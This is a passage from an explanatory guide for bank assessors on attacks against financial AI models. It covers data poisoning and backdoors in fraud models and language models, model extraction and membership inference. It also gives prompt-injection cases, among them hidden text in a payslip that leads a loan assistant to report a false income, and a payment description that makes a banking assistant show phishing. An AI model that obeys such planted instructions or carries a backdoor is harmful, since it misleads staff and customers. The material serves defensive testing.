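Thirteen payments would have been enough, because 90/113 is just under Larkfield's threshold of 0.8. If the ring had spread its 200 payments among 100,000 supermarket purchases with 50 known frauds, the share of frauds would have fallen only from 0.0500% to 0.0499%. So the assessor needs to know how much of the data an attacker could supply for the kind of payment he wants to get through, because his share of the whole file is a poor guide to the risk.

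Some evidence for this comes from language models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a training set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples or 0.4% of the whole set, was enough to make the attack succeed on more than 90% of requests that contained a trigger phrase.

Larkfield still has to measure the effect on its own model, because real models score each kind of payment partly from what they learn about similar payments, and they may ignore a group this small. The experiments with flipped labels also don't show how many frauds a ring could keep undisputed.

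The assessor can take 200 old frauds of one kind, label them as genuine, retrain a copy of the model on them and test it on other frauds of the same kind. She should repeat this several times because training involves some randomness. Suppose the test file has 1,000 frauds, 20 of them of this kind. The normal model catches 900, including 18 of the 20, and the poisoned copy catches 890, including 8 of the 20. Overall recall has fallen only from 90% to 89%, which might be put down to chance, but recall for this kind of fraud has fallen from 90% to 40%.

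### Applicants the lender turned away

Rejected applicants leave a related gap in a lender's data. A lender might receive 1,000 applications from self-employed people and accept the 100 with the best scores. If five of them default, the lender has a default rate of 5% for the people it accepted and no default data for the other 900. If 8% of those 900 would have defaulted, the lender has turned away 828 good borrowers, and its next training set won't contain any of them.

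Poisoned training data that makes a credit model accept bad borrowers eventually leads to defaults, which the lender can investigate. If the poisoning instead makes the model reject good borrowers, the lender has no repayment records to reveal the mistake, so it can last through many rounds of retraining.

The lender can fill part of the gap by making small loans to a random sample of people it would normally reject. With 50 loans of £2,000 and a true default rate of 8%, it would expect four defaults and lose at most £8,000 on them. But four defaults in 50 loans is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 19%, so the lender would have to repeat the exercise before relying on the result.

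### Why a backdoor passes accuracy tests

The bribed clerk in Larkfield's threat table could plant a backdoor by marking every disputed payment at one shop as "customer error" until the model learns to treat payments there as genuine. The shop is then the backdoor's trigger. If the bank tests the model on 100,000 payments and five of them are frauds at that shop, missing all five lowers its accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points. In rule-based software, a reviewer could find the line of code that exempts the shop.

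Zeng and colleagues describe a face recognition test in which Kutbi (2025) added a small pattern to a few training photographs. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the pattern was present, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

Searching the training data for unusual records may not help. *CatBack* (2025) tested backdoors in models that read tables, as most fraud and credit models do. One table held about 26,000 census records, 520 of them poisoned. Isolation Forest, a common method for finding unusual records, flagged 520 records, all of them clean. A second method, DBSCAN, found 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 clean ones. Neither result comes from bank data, but both methods look for unusual records, and poisoned records can look normal.

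Testing a suspicious batch by itself can also miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to plant a backdoor on its own but planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. They attribute this to the clean examples helping the model identify the trigger as the feature linked to the bad behaviour. An assessor should therefore test suspicious records together with the normal training data.

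Retraining on clean data removes some backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the simplest kind stopped working in one small language model and worked less than 5% of the time in another. Another kind, planted by editing the model directly, still worked about half the time.

### The 250-document study

Banks rarely train their own language models, so they depend on data that others collected, much of it from the public web. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this data to poison a model, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

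Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random fragments of words. Models of every size learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but none learned this reliably from 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

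This is consistent with Larkfield's case, where the attacker's share of similar payments mattered. The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so the attacker supplied nearly all the examples containing it, however much clean text the model was trained on. Larkfield's fraud ring, by contrast, had to outweigh 90 correctly labelled frauds.

The result is narrow. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which at a bank would cause a nuisance or an outage, not a theft. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, more training on clean data gradually weakened that backdoor. Anthropic itself cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training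 data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how difficult that is for someone who posts comments on websites. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments. In a simulation, text-extraction software kept 72% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that remove poor text. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. This would be a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program, although websites may block such programs and AI companies' own filters may be stricter than the public ones in the simulation.

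The closest follow-up planted a more harmful behaviour, so it is not an exact replication. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models that were to become software agents and planted a backdoor that made them issue an attacker's command. The backdoor survived three further stages of clean training. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and the trigger was a piece of ordinary text, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of the test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was about 10%. The poisoned models scored 58.5% on a set of general ability tests and the clean one 58.3%, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

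But 0.1% of the text was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 tries. They ran this test once with the rare trigger. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish.

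It isn't clear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, but ordinary later training removed most of it from their larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shift towards the favoured company dropped from 19 percentage points to under 3. The results may differ because the first attack taught a fixed response to a trigger, while the second taught an opinion. A bank that buys a much larger model has no good reason to assume that either trend continues at that size.

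### Models trained jointly by several banks

Banks see only their own customers' fraud, so some have an interest in training a model together. In *federated learning*, each bank trains the shared model on its own records and sends only the proposed changes in parameters to a central server, which combines them:

new parameter = old parameter + average of the banks' proposed changes

No bank has to reveal its customers' data, but Zeng and colleagues point out that this is also the weakness, because the server can't inspect the records behind a proposal.

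Suppose ten banks are training a fraud model together. Nine of them each propose raising the weight on new payees by about 0.1. The tenth, which an attacker controls, proposes lowering it by 2.9. The average change is (9 × 0.1 − 2.9) / 10 = −0.2, so the weight falls even though nine of the ten banks proposed raising it.

The server can remove the −2.9 by discarding the highest and lowest proposals before averaging, a method called the *trimmed mean*. A patient attacker would instead propose +0.05, which an honest bank with unusual customers might also send. That lowers the average by only 0.005, but the attacker can do it in every round. The honest banks' later proposals will partly reverse the effect. Zeng and colleagues describe published attacks of this sort, which push steadily in one direction or copy the statistical pattern of honest updates, and others that plant a backdoor.

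Because banks have different customers, an unusual proposal is hard to judge. Since Zeng and colleagues extend several results from images and other data to finance, a group of banks should measure the risk on its own model by having one member simulate an attack. The members can also agree to cap the size of each bank's proposal, and test each new version of the model on a set of frauds stored on the central server.

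### Two Sigma and the insider

Outsiders and insiders can poison data and models that never leave the building, although some firms assume that nobody can. Larkfield keeps its training data in-house, but thieves make some of the payments in the data, customers decide which payments to dispute, and another company supplies the device risk scores. Larkfield's engineers and the clerks who set the labels could also poison the data or models from inside.

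Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades largely on its models' forecasts. In January 2025 the SEC found that, between November 2021 and August 2023, an employee who built models there had made unauthorised changes to 14 models in live use. Some of the firm's funds and client accounts earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to a $90 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty also settled a separate charge about its agreements with departing staff.

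Staff could edit a database of parameters that the live models read, so a code review would not have revealed the changes. Employees had identified this weakness by March 2019, according to the SEC, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. In September 2025 US prosecutors charged a former researcher, alleging that he had changed parameters to increase his pay.

The case shows that one person with ordinary access can alter live models for nearly two years. It isn't evidence that outsiders can poison training data, which is a different attack with different obstacles. But it is better documented than most of the laboratory experiments, and it involved real clients and a known loss. Conventional access controls could have prevented it.

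### Model files and silent updates

Banks usually receive outside models as files or use them as services on the supplier's computers. Opening a model file can be dangerous because many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can include instructions the computer runs when it loads the file. In 2024 JFrog, a software security company, reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. This is a conventional software attack with conventional remedies. Engineers can require a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, and open new files on an isolated machine.

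A file that is safe to open can still contain a poisoned model. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, edited a public language model so that it gave a false answer about the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name almost identical to the original developer's. The model's scores on a standard test barely changed. A bank can avoid this kind of impersonation by checking who published the file, but that check won't detect a backdoor planted before the real developer released the model.

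With a service, the supplier can change the model overnight. Suppose Larkfield's fraud model gives a weight of 2 to the device risk score, and the company that supplies that score updates its own model so that every device scores 0.1 higher. Each payment's z rises by 0.2. A payment that used to go through with a z of 1.3 and a fraud score of 0.79 now has a z of 1.5 and a fraud score of 0.82, so Larkfield blocks it.

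Updates can make language models worse at some tasks too. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. They could make the comparison because OpenAI offered dated versions. A bank should ask its supplier for dated versions, so that it can stay on the old one while it tests the new one.

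### Many firms, one provider

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies made up 44% of the model providers that British financial firms named. Relying on a few suppliers is also a risk with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks.

That failure was obvious within minutes, but a weakness in a shared model can go unnoticed. Sharing a model also makes attacks more profitable, because a criminal can reuse the same attack on several banks. If he has to spend £50,000 to find a document that fools a particular language model and would make £5,000 from each bank, he loses money by attacking one bank, breaks even at ten, and profits from every further bank that uses the same model.

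Larkfield has a small version of this problem, since its loan assistant and payments agent use the same language model. A second supplier would help during an outage but might not help against poisoning, because two suppliers may have trained their models on the same web pages. The bank can run its own attacks on both models and count how many succeed against both. It also needs a way to do its most important jobs without either model, such as having staff who can pay urgent invoices by hand.

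### Whose risk is a supplier's model?

A bank still carries risk from a model it buys, though managers sometimes treat that risk as the supplier's. Customers will complain to the bank, and the supplier may have to pay compensation, but usually only up to a limit. If Larkfield pays £200,000 a year for its language model and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, the bank would bear at least £1.8 million of a £2 million loss on the payments agent.

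US bank regulators wrote in 2023 that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibilities, and British regulators take the same view of outsourcing. In June 2026 CNA, a Singaporean news channel, reported from unnamed sources that US examiners were asking banks how they make sure that AI suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards. The examiners also asked how a bank would leave a supplier after a security breach.

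The OCC's new framework suggests an inventory that links each use of AI to its provider, permissions and fallback arrangements, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Although the OCC does not require it, the law firm advises banks to make providers keep that information current and to put any expansion of an agent's access through change control.

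A contract should also require the supplier to notify the bank before changing the model, early enough for the bank to run its tests. Thirty days' notice might suit a loan assistant, but urgent security fixes should not have to wait that long, so the contract needs a faster route for them.

### What to check before a new version goes live

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record of where each label and input came from | A clerk or partner whose labels suddenly change | Frauds that nobody disputed |
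| Signed model versions | Changes made after approval | Poison that was there at approval |
| Separation of duties | One insider acting alone | Two insiders together; thieves' own payments |
| Held-out comparison set | Worse results on known kinds of fraud | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the set |
| Notice from suppliers | Changes the supplier announces | Changes the supplier doesn't know about |

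To sign a version, software first turns the model file into a short code, called a *hash*, which changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The person who approves the model signs the hash with a secret digital key, and the bank's servers won't load a file without a matching signature. The signature also has to cover the decision threshold and any parameters stored elsewhere, or an insider could change those instead, as happened at Two Sigma. Signing doesn't work for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, because the bank never receives the file.

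With separation of duties, the clerk who labels a payment cannot approve the training set, and the engineer who builds a model cannot deploy it. Larkfield could also have a second clerk recheck a random sample of disputed payments, including some from every shop with an unusual number of "customer errors".

Nobody who can edit the training data should have access to the comparison set. Its labels shouldn't come only from customers' disputes, because a fraud that nobody disputed would be mislabelled as legitimate in both sets. Larkfield can find some of these frauds by phoning customers to ask whether they made a payment. If it calls about 60 payments chosen at random from a million, it has only about a 1% chance of reaching one of the fraud ring's 200 victims. But if the assessor first picks a type of payment whose scores have dropped sharply since the last version of the model, and 5% of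 those payments are undisputed frauds, 60 calls about them have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

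## Measuring what a model reveals

An assessor also has to test what outsiders can learn from a model. The written rules in conventional software contain no customer data, so a thief normally has to break into a database or find a bug to steal customer records. Training a model leaves traces of those records in its parameters, so an attacker may be able to learn about them from the model's answers to permitted queries.

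| Attack | What the attacker needs | What he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Many answers, preferably with exact scores | A copy of the model |
| Membership inference | A person's record and the model's answer for it | Evidence that the record was in the training data |
| Reconstruction of training data | Usually the model's parameters | Approximate records, normally without names |
| Recovery of memorised text | Many outputs from a language model | Passages of training text, sometimes with names |

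### Copying the fraud score

The simple fraud model used earlier to explain evasion has four parameters:

z = −3 + 0.002 × (amount in £) + 1.5 × (new device) + 1 × (night)

Suppose the bank sells this model as a service to shops and returns the exact score for each payment they submit. An attacker who opens an account can turn each score back into z, which statisticians call the log-odds:

z = ln(score / (1 − score))

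Because z is a weighted sum of the inputs, four suitable queries are enough.

| Amount | Device | Time | Score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | Known | Day | 0.1192 | −2 |
| £1,000 | Known | Day | 0.2689 | −1 |
| £500 | New | Day | 0.3775 | −0.5 |
| £500 | Known | Night | 0.2689 | −1 |

Adding £500 raises z by 1, so each pound adds 0.002. Switching to a new device adds 1.5, and switching to night adds 1. The £500 in the top row contributes 1 to z, so the remaining −3 is the constant. The attacker would have learned nothing about the effect of devices or night-time from four queries that changed only the amount.

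The method comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), who built on earlier work on copying linear classifiers. They trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, then copied them using only the public query interface. Copying an Amazon model trained on census records took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. Copying a BigML decision tree trained on a public set of German loan applicants took 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

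### Making copying more expensive

The bank could round its scores. If it rounds to two decimal places, the four queries above give slightly wrong parameters, but all four payment limits in the copy are still within £5 of the bank's. If it rounds to one, the limits are wrong by £100 to £190, and the attacker needs more queries to correct them. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attack on regression models. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that didn't use scores.

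If the service returns only "approve" or "block", the attacker can find each limit by repeatedly halving the range, as the thief with six stolen cards did. Eleven queries locate a limit below £2,048 to within £1. The attacker needs three such searches, or 33 queries, to find the limits for a known device by day (£1,500), a new device by day (£750) and a known device at night (£1,000). He can then calculate the limit for a new device at night, because a new device lowers the limit by £750 and night-time lowers it by £500. This gives him a copy that makes the same decisions, though he doesn't know the scores. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on simple two-way classifiers, hiding the scores raised the number of queries about fiftyfold, to an average of 2,050.

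Query limits also slow an attacker. At 50 queries a day, copying the German loan tree would take 23 days, or less than three days with ten accounts. Debevoise's *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024), a law firm's commentary on a US Treasury report, suggests limiting how much a user can learn in one session. An attacker can start another session, so the bank should also look for groups of accounts that send similar queries.

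Complex models are harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 108,000 queries to reach 98% to 99% agreement with small neural networks. A decade later, *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested copying several kinds of model with at most 1,000 queries. The copies agreed with the originals 50% to 92% of the time on data about crops and handwritten digits. The attacker received the models' probabilities, knew which kind of model was being copied, and had some similar data.

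Even a poor copy may be good enough for a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack on image models in which a copy that agreed with the original about 80% of the time was enough to design inputs that fooled the original. A bank's model may therefore be vulnerable to evasion even if nobody can copy it exactly.

### Was this person in the training data?

The harm from membership inference depends on the training data. If Larkfield trained a model only on customers who had missed loan repayments, showing that a neighbour's record was in the data would reveal that she had missed repayments. Showing that she was in the card-fraud data would reveal only that she had a Larkfield card.

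Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, but some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed an attack that allows for this. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the target's record and half without it. He then compares the real model's confidence with both groups:

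ratio = (likelihood of this confidence with the record) / (likelihood without it)

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the person's record, so he learns only that it was used.

Testers should report two rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies. The *false-positive rate* is the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as training records. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less.

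Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose testers try two attacks on 1,000 training records and 1,000 other records. The first identifies 100 of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, so its accuracy is 52.5%. The second classifies 60% of the records in each group correctly but is never certain about any of them. The first attack exposes 100 people even though its average accuracy is lower.

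The false-positive rate matters even more when few of the people an attacker checks were in the data. With a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker who checks 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members gets 100 correct matches and 990 false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would get the same 100 correct matches but only 99 false ones.

### Results on credit and shopping records

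In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on a tabular foundation model, a large model that uses labelled records supplied with each new case to predict its label without further training. The attacks tried to identify the records that the bank would supply with each query, not the records used to train the model. On 1,000 German credit records, an attacker who saw the model's predicted probabilities identified 10.9% of the supplied records at a false-positive rate of 1%.

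The table shows averages over five data sets, most of them not financial. Guessing would find 1%.

| Attacker's access | Records found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sees decisions only | 1.4% |
| Sees probabilities | 9.9% |
| Sees decisions and can add records | 29.7% |
| Sees probabilities and can add records | 75.4% |

Hiding the probabilities helped a great deal against an attacker who could only query the model, but less against one who could add records, as a partner that supplies some of a bank's data might be able to.

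Models that banks train in the ordinary way can also reveal which records they were trained on. *Boosted trees*, which add the outputs of many small decision trees, are popular for fraud and credit scoring. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports an attack on boosted trees that identified about 22% of the training records from a standard dataset of shoppers' purchases, with no false positives. The trees were up to seven levels deep, and shallower trees leaked less. Limiting the depth may therefore improve privacy, though it may reduce accuracy.

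Banks should also ask what data a supplier used to train its model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found leaks from two models trained entirely on real tables, but no significant leak from two others trained wholly or mostly on artificial data.

A firm that replaces customer records with synthetic ones still needs to test what the synthetic data reveals. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, found that no single attack on synthetic data worked best across models and data sets, so testers should run several. They should also look at the risk to the most exposed individuals, which an average over all the records can hide. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) found that some records in maternal-health data were highly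 vulnerable in ordinary models.

Larkfield's assessor can run these attacks on an offline copy of the card-fraud model. She needs at least 10,000 records that were not in the training data, because with only 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would depend on a single record.

### Rebuilding records and recovering text

An attacker who has the model itself may be able to rebuild training records he has never seen. In 2024 Ferry and colleagues recovered complete training sets from some random forests, using only information that a common software library stores with the model. *TimberStrike* (2025) describes a similar attack on boosted trees that several organisations train together.

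Boosted-tree software keeps a running total for each branch to help decide where to split the data. If the model starts by giving every borrower a 50% chance of default, each borrower adds 0.25 to the total in the first tree, so a branch with a total of 0.75 contains three borrowers. If that branch covers incomes from £61,000 to £61,500 and ages 47 to 48, another bank in the group learns the three borrowers' approximate incomes and ages, though it would still have to identify them.

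Language models can memorise whole passages of their training text, especially ones that appear many times. Researchers led by Carlini had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, then checked 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorised. They found that 604 repeated training text word for word, and some of these included people's names and contact details. If Larkfield trained its loan assistant further on old letters to customers, the assistant could repeat passages from them, including personal details.

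The assessor can measure memorisation by adding to the training data a fake letter that contains a random six-digit reference number. After training, she compares the probability the model gives to the planted number with those of all other six-digit numbers. The planted number has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ranking among the top ten of the million possibilities by luck. She should repeat the test with numbers that appear once, ten times and a hundred times in the training data.

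Membership inference also works on text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that write by filling in gaps over several passes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% to 18% of the training passages, depending on the type of text. The attacker must already have a passage to test it, so this attack alone wouldn't give him the text of a customer's letter.

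### Limiting leaks with noise

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect what a model reveals. Engineers add random noise during training or to the results, so that the model would probably behave much the same without that record. In mathematical terms, for any possible set of results:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. The probability of any training outcome with the record is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ, and the same limit applies with "with" and "without" swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an ε of 1 limits any membership attack to a true-positive rate of about 2.7%. An ε of 10 gives no useful limit, because e^10 is about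 22,000.

Wahdany and colleagues divided the private records among several copies of a model and had the copies vote on labels for made-up records. One person's record could change only one copy's vote, and random noise hid that change. The bank would then give the model the made-up records instead of the real ones.

Differential privacy reduced the attack on the German credit data almost to guessing at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, though the guarantee at ε = 10 would not rule out a stronger attack. Across the five data sets, model accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 76.7% without privacy to 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1. Guessing would score 50%, so the stricter setting removed most of the model's value.

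Those data sets had only about 750 to 5,400 records. A bank with a million records would normally lose less accuracy, because each record has less effect on the model. But noise that hides individuals can also hide a new type of fraud that has affected only a few customers.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent someone from copying a model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero. The program is perfectly private, but anyone could copy the resulting model with a few queries.

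### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lenders can't keep everything about their models secret. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *XposedMIA* that US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and EU law provides for explanations of some decisions by high-risk AI systems. These explanations help applicants correct mistakes and improve their chances next time, but they may also help attackers.

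How much an explanation helps an attacker copy a model depends on its type. Some explanations rank the inputs that mattered most, such as a high level of debt. Magara and colleagues found that using these rankings to choose queries gave no overall advantage over choosing inputs at random. LIME, a popular tool, also returned cut-off values for each input, which improved the copies' agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But the attacker could usually calculate equally useful values from a small sample of their own data, so withholding LIME's values would not have stopped the attack.

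A *counterfactual explanation* tells the applicant what change would have led to approval, and it can reveal much more. Suppose a lender approves applicants when:

income in £ thousands + 2 × (years at current address) ≥ 50

An applicant who earns £30,000 and has lived at her address for five years scores 40. If the lender looks for the smallest change that would let her pass, measured by straight-line distance, it tells her that she would need £32,000 and nine years. The suggested increases, 2 (in thousands of pounds) and 4 (in years), show that a year counts twice as much as £1,000. Applying those weights to the suggested values gives the pass mark, 32 + 2 × 9 = 50, so this one explanation reveals the entire rule.

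*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one exact counterfactual is enough to extract any linear model under distance measures of this kind. With some other measures, the attacker may need one more counterfactual than there are inputs. For example, if the lender minimised the sum of the changes, it would tell the applicant only to wait until she had ten years at her address, and she would learn nothing about the weight on income.

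In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used counterfactuals to make exact copies of decision trees and random forests. Their tests on decision trees included two credit data sets. However, the attack needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within any range of inputs the attacker chooses, and Magara and colleagues say real services rarely offer this.

Explanations can also reveal whose records a model was trained on. A counterfactual explanation shows roughly how far a person's record is from the point where the decision would change, and this distance often differs between training records and others. Hamdache and colleagues used this distance to infer whether a person's record was in the training data, with one query per person and success rates of up to 0.95. The attacker first needed about 30 records whose membership he already knew.

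A lender can reduce these risks without giving vague reasons. It can explain the main factors in a real applicant's decision without offering unlimited exact counterfactuals through an anonymous online calculator. It should also test the explanations together with the scores, since an attacker will use both.

### Documents the assistant can open

An assistant can reveal private information that its model never learned. Many assistants use *retrieval*, in which search software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. If the search runs with the assistant's access rights instead of the user's, a junior employee who asks about a client could get a summary of a confidential takeover file. This is an ordinary permissions fault, and engineers can fix it by passing the model only the search results that the user is allowed to open. Telling the model to keep restricted documents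 secret is much less reliable.

The assessor can put a fake document with a unique phrase in each restricted folder, then ask the assistant about it from accounts without access. She should also check whether the assistant can piece together restricted facts. For example, an employee who cannot open the takeover file might still learn about the deal by asking which executives have been meeting the same lawyers. According to CNA's sources, US bank examiners are asking whether AI tools can access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Attackers can also steal documents by planting instructions in text that the assistant reads, which needs a separate test.

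Employees can leak data simply by pasting it into an outside chatbot. In 2023 Samsung restricted the use of such tools after engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. The chatbot's provider may keep the text or, depending on the contract, use it for training. Stored text can also leak through ordinary bugs, such as one in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Banks can block unapproved tools and scan outgoing text for account numbers, but staff are more likely to comply if they have an approved tool that meets their needs.

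### Does keeping a model secret protect it?

Some firms rely on secrecy to protect their models. This helps, since the attack on random forests requires access to the stored model, and even simple copying takes longer when the model doesn't return scores. But a model has to answer queries to be useful, and each answer reveals some information about it. A transfer attack may need no practice queries, and former employees may already know how the model works.

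Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. A bank can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a fraud model may take weeks, and the new one will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses.

Larkfield's assessor can measure how much the bank depends on keeping its model secret by repeating her evasion test with white-box access. If the attack success rate rises from 30% to 80%, the bank needs a control that still works when the thief has a copy of the model, such as a limit on how much a new device can spend in a day.

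## Testing language models that read outside documents

An applicant can mislead Larkfield's loan assistant without knowing anything about its parameters, because the assistant reads whatever he uploads. Suppose he takes home £1,900 a month and wants to borrow £25,000. Before uploading his payslip, he adds a sentence in white letters on the white background, asking the language model to give a much higher income in its summary.

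The bank's software extracts all the text from the file, including the white letters. It adds this text to the bank's instructions for summarising the applicant's finances and sends everything to the model as one prompt. The model predicts the words of a summary from the whole prompt. If it follows the added sentence, the summary gives his income as £3,900, and the loan officer bases her decision on that figure.

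Unlike forgery, prompt injection leaves the visible payslip genuine, so his employer would confirm it while the summary stayed wrong. He could also use the injected sentence to tell the model to leave out missed repayments, or to add something to one of the emails that nobody checks.

An older document scanner that follows a written rule, such as "copy the number to the right of Net pay", would ignore the sentence. It would also fail on payslips with a different layout, which is one reason to use a language model instead.

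### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is *direct* when the person using the model types the instruction, for example into a bank's chat window. It is *indirect* when someone plants the instruction in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. The payslip attack is indirect because the assistant works for the loan officer.

A bank transfer can carry an indirect injection. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of the assistant in a Dutch bank's app. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and could then show a personalised phishing message inside the app. Both work for Blue41, a company that sells security for AI assistants.

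Testing a model only by typing hostile messages into a chat window may make it look safer than it is. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have faced a similar problem with databases. Typing a database command into a web form's surname field, as in the earlier example, is called SQL injection, after the language used to query many databases. It works when a program copies the visitor's text directly into its own command.

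Programmers prevent SQL injection with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the command with a blank where the surname goes, and the database works out what the command will do. The program supplies the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames on file. If an attacker types SQL into the form, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and doesn't run it.

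A language model has no such blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from data. Developers can put markers around the payslip and train the model to give the bank's text priority. But the model learns that priority from examples, much as a fraud model learns its weights, so unfamiliar wording can still get past it. The bank also can't stop the payslip from influencing the output, because a summary has to depend on the document.

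David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks engineers will probably never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. He compares it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix the ordinary form of this problem, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises firms to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds, and to consider not using one if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

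Some later results look more encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that combining the model with two further defences cut the attack success rate to about zero.

These results suggest that injection is becoming much harder against the best models, so a bank's choice of model matters. They don't refute David C's argument, though. A parameterised query stops even inputs that nobody has thought of yet, and a success rate near zero on the tested attacks doesn't show that a model can do the same.

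### Tests on financial tasks

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workflows, such as approving loans and reviewing insurance claims, in which an agent could change a database. They judged attacks by what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They ran 856 attacks on each of ten models, and the average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max.

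The attacks used eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses. At least one technique worked on 26% of the weaknesses with Haiku and 21% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the average attack success rate was slightly higher against Sonnet, at 7.4%. A bank that compared only the averages would choose Haiku, but an attacker who tried all eight techniques would succeed on more weaknesses with Haiku than with Sonnet. On most models, asking the agent to play a role worked better than disguising the request in code.

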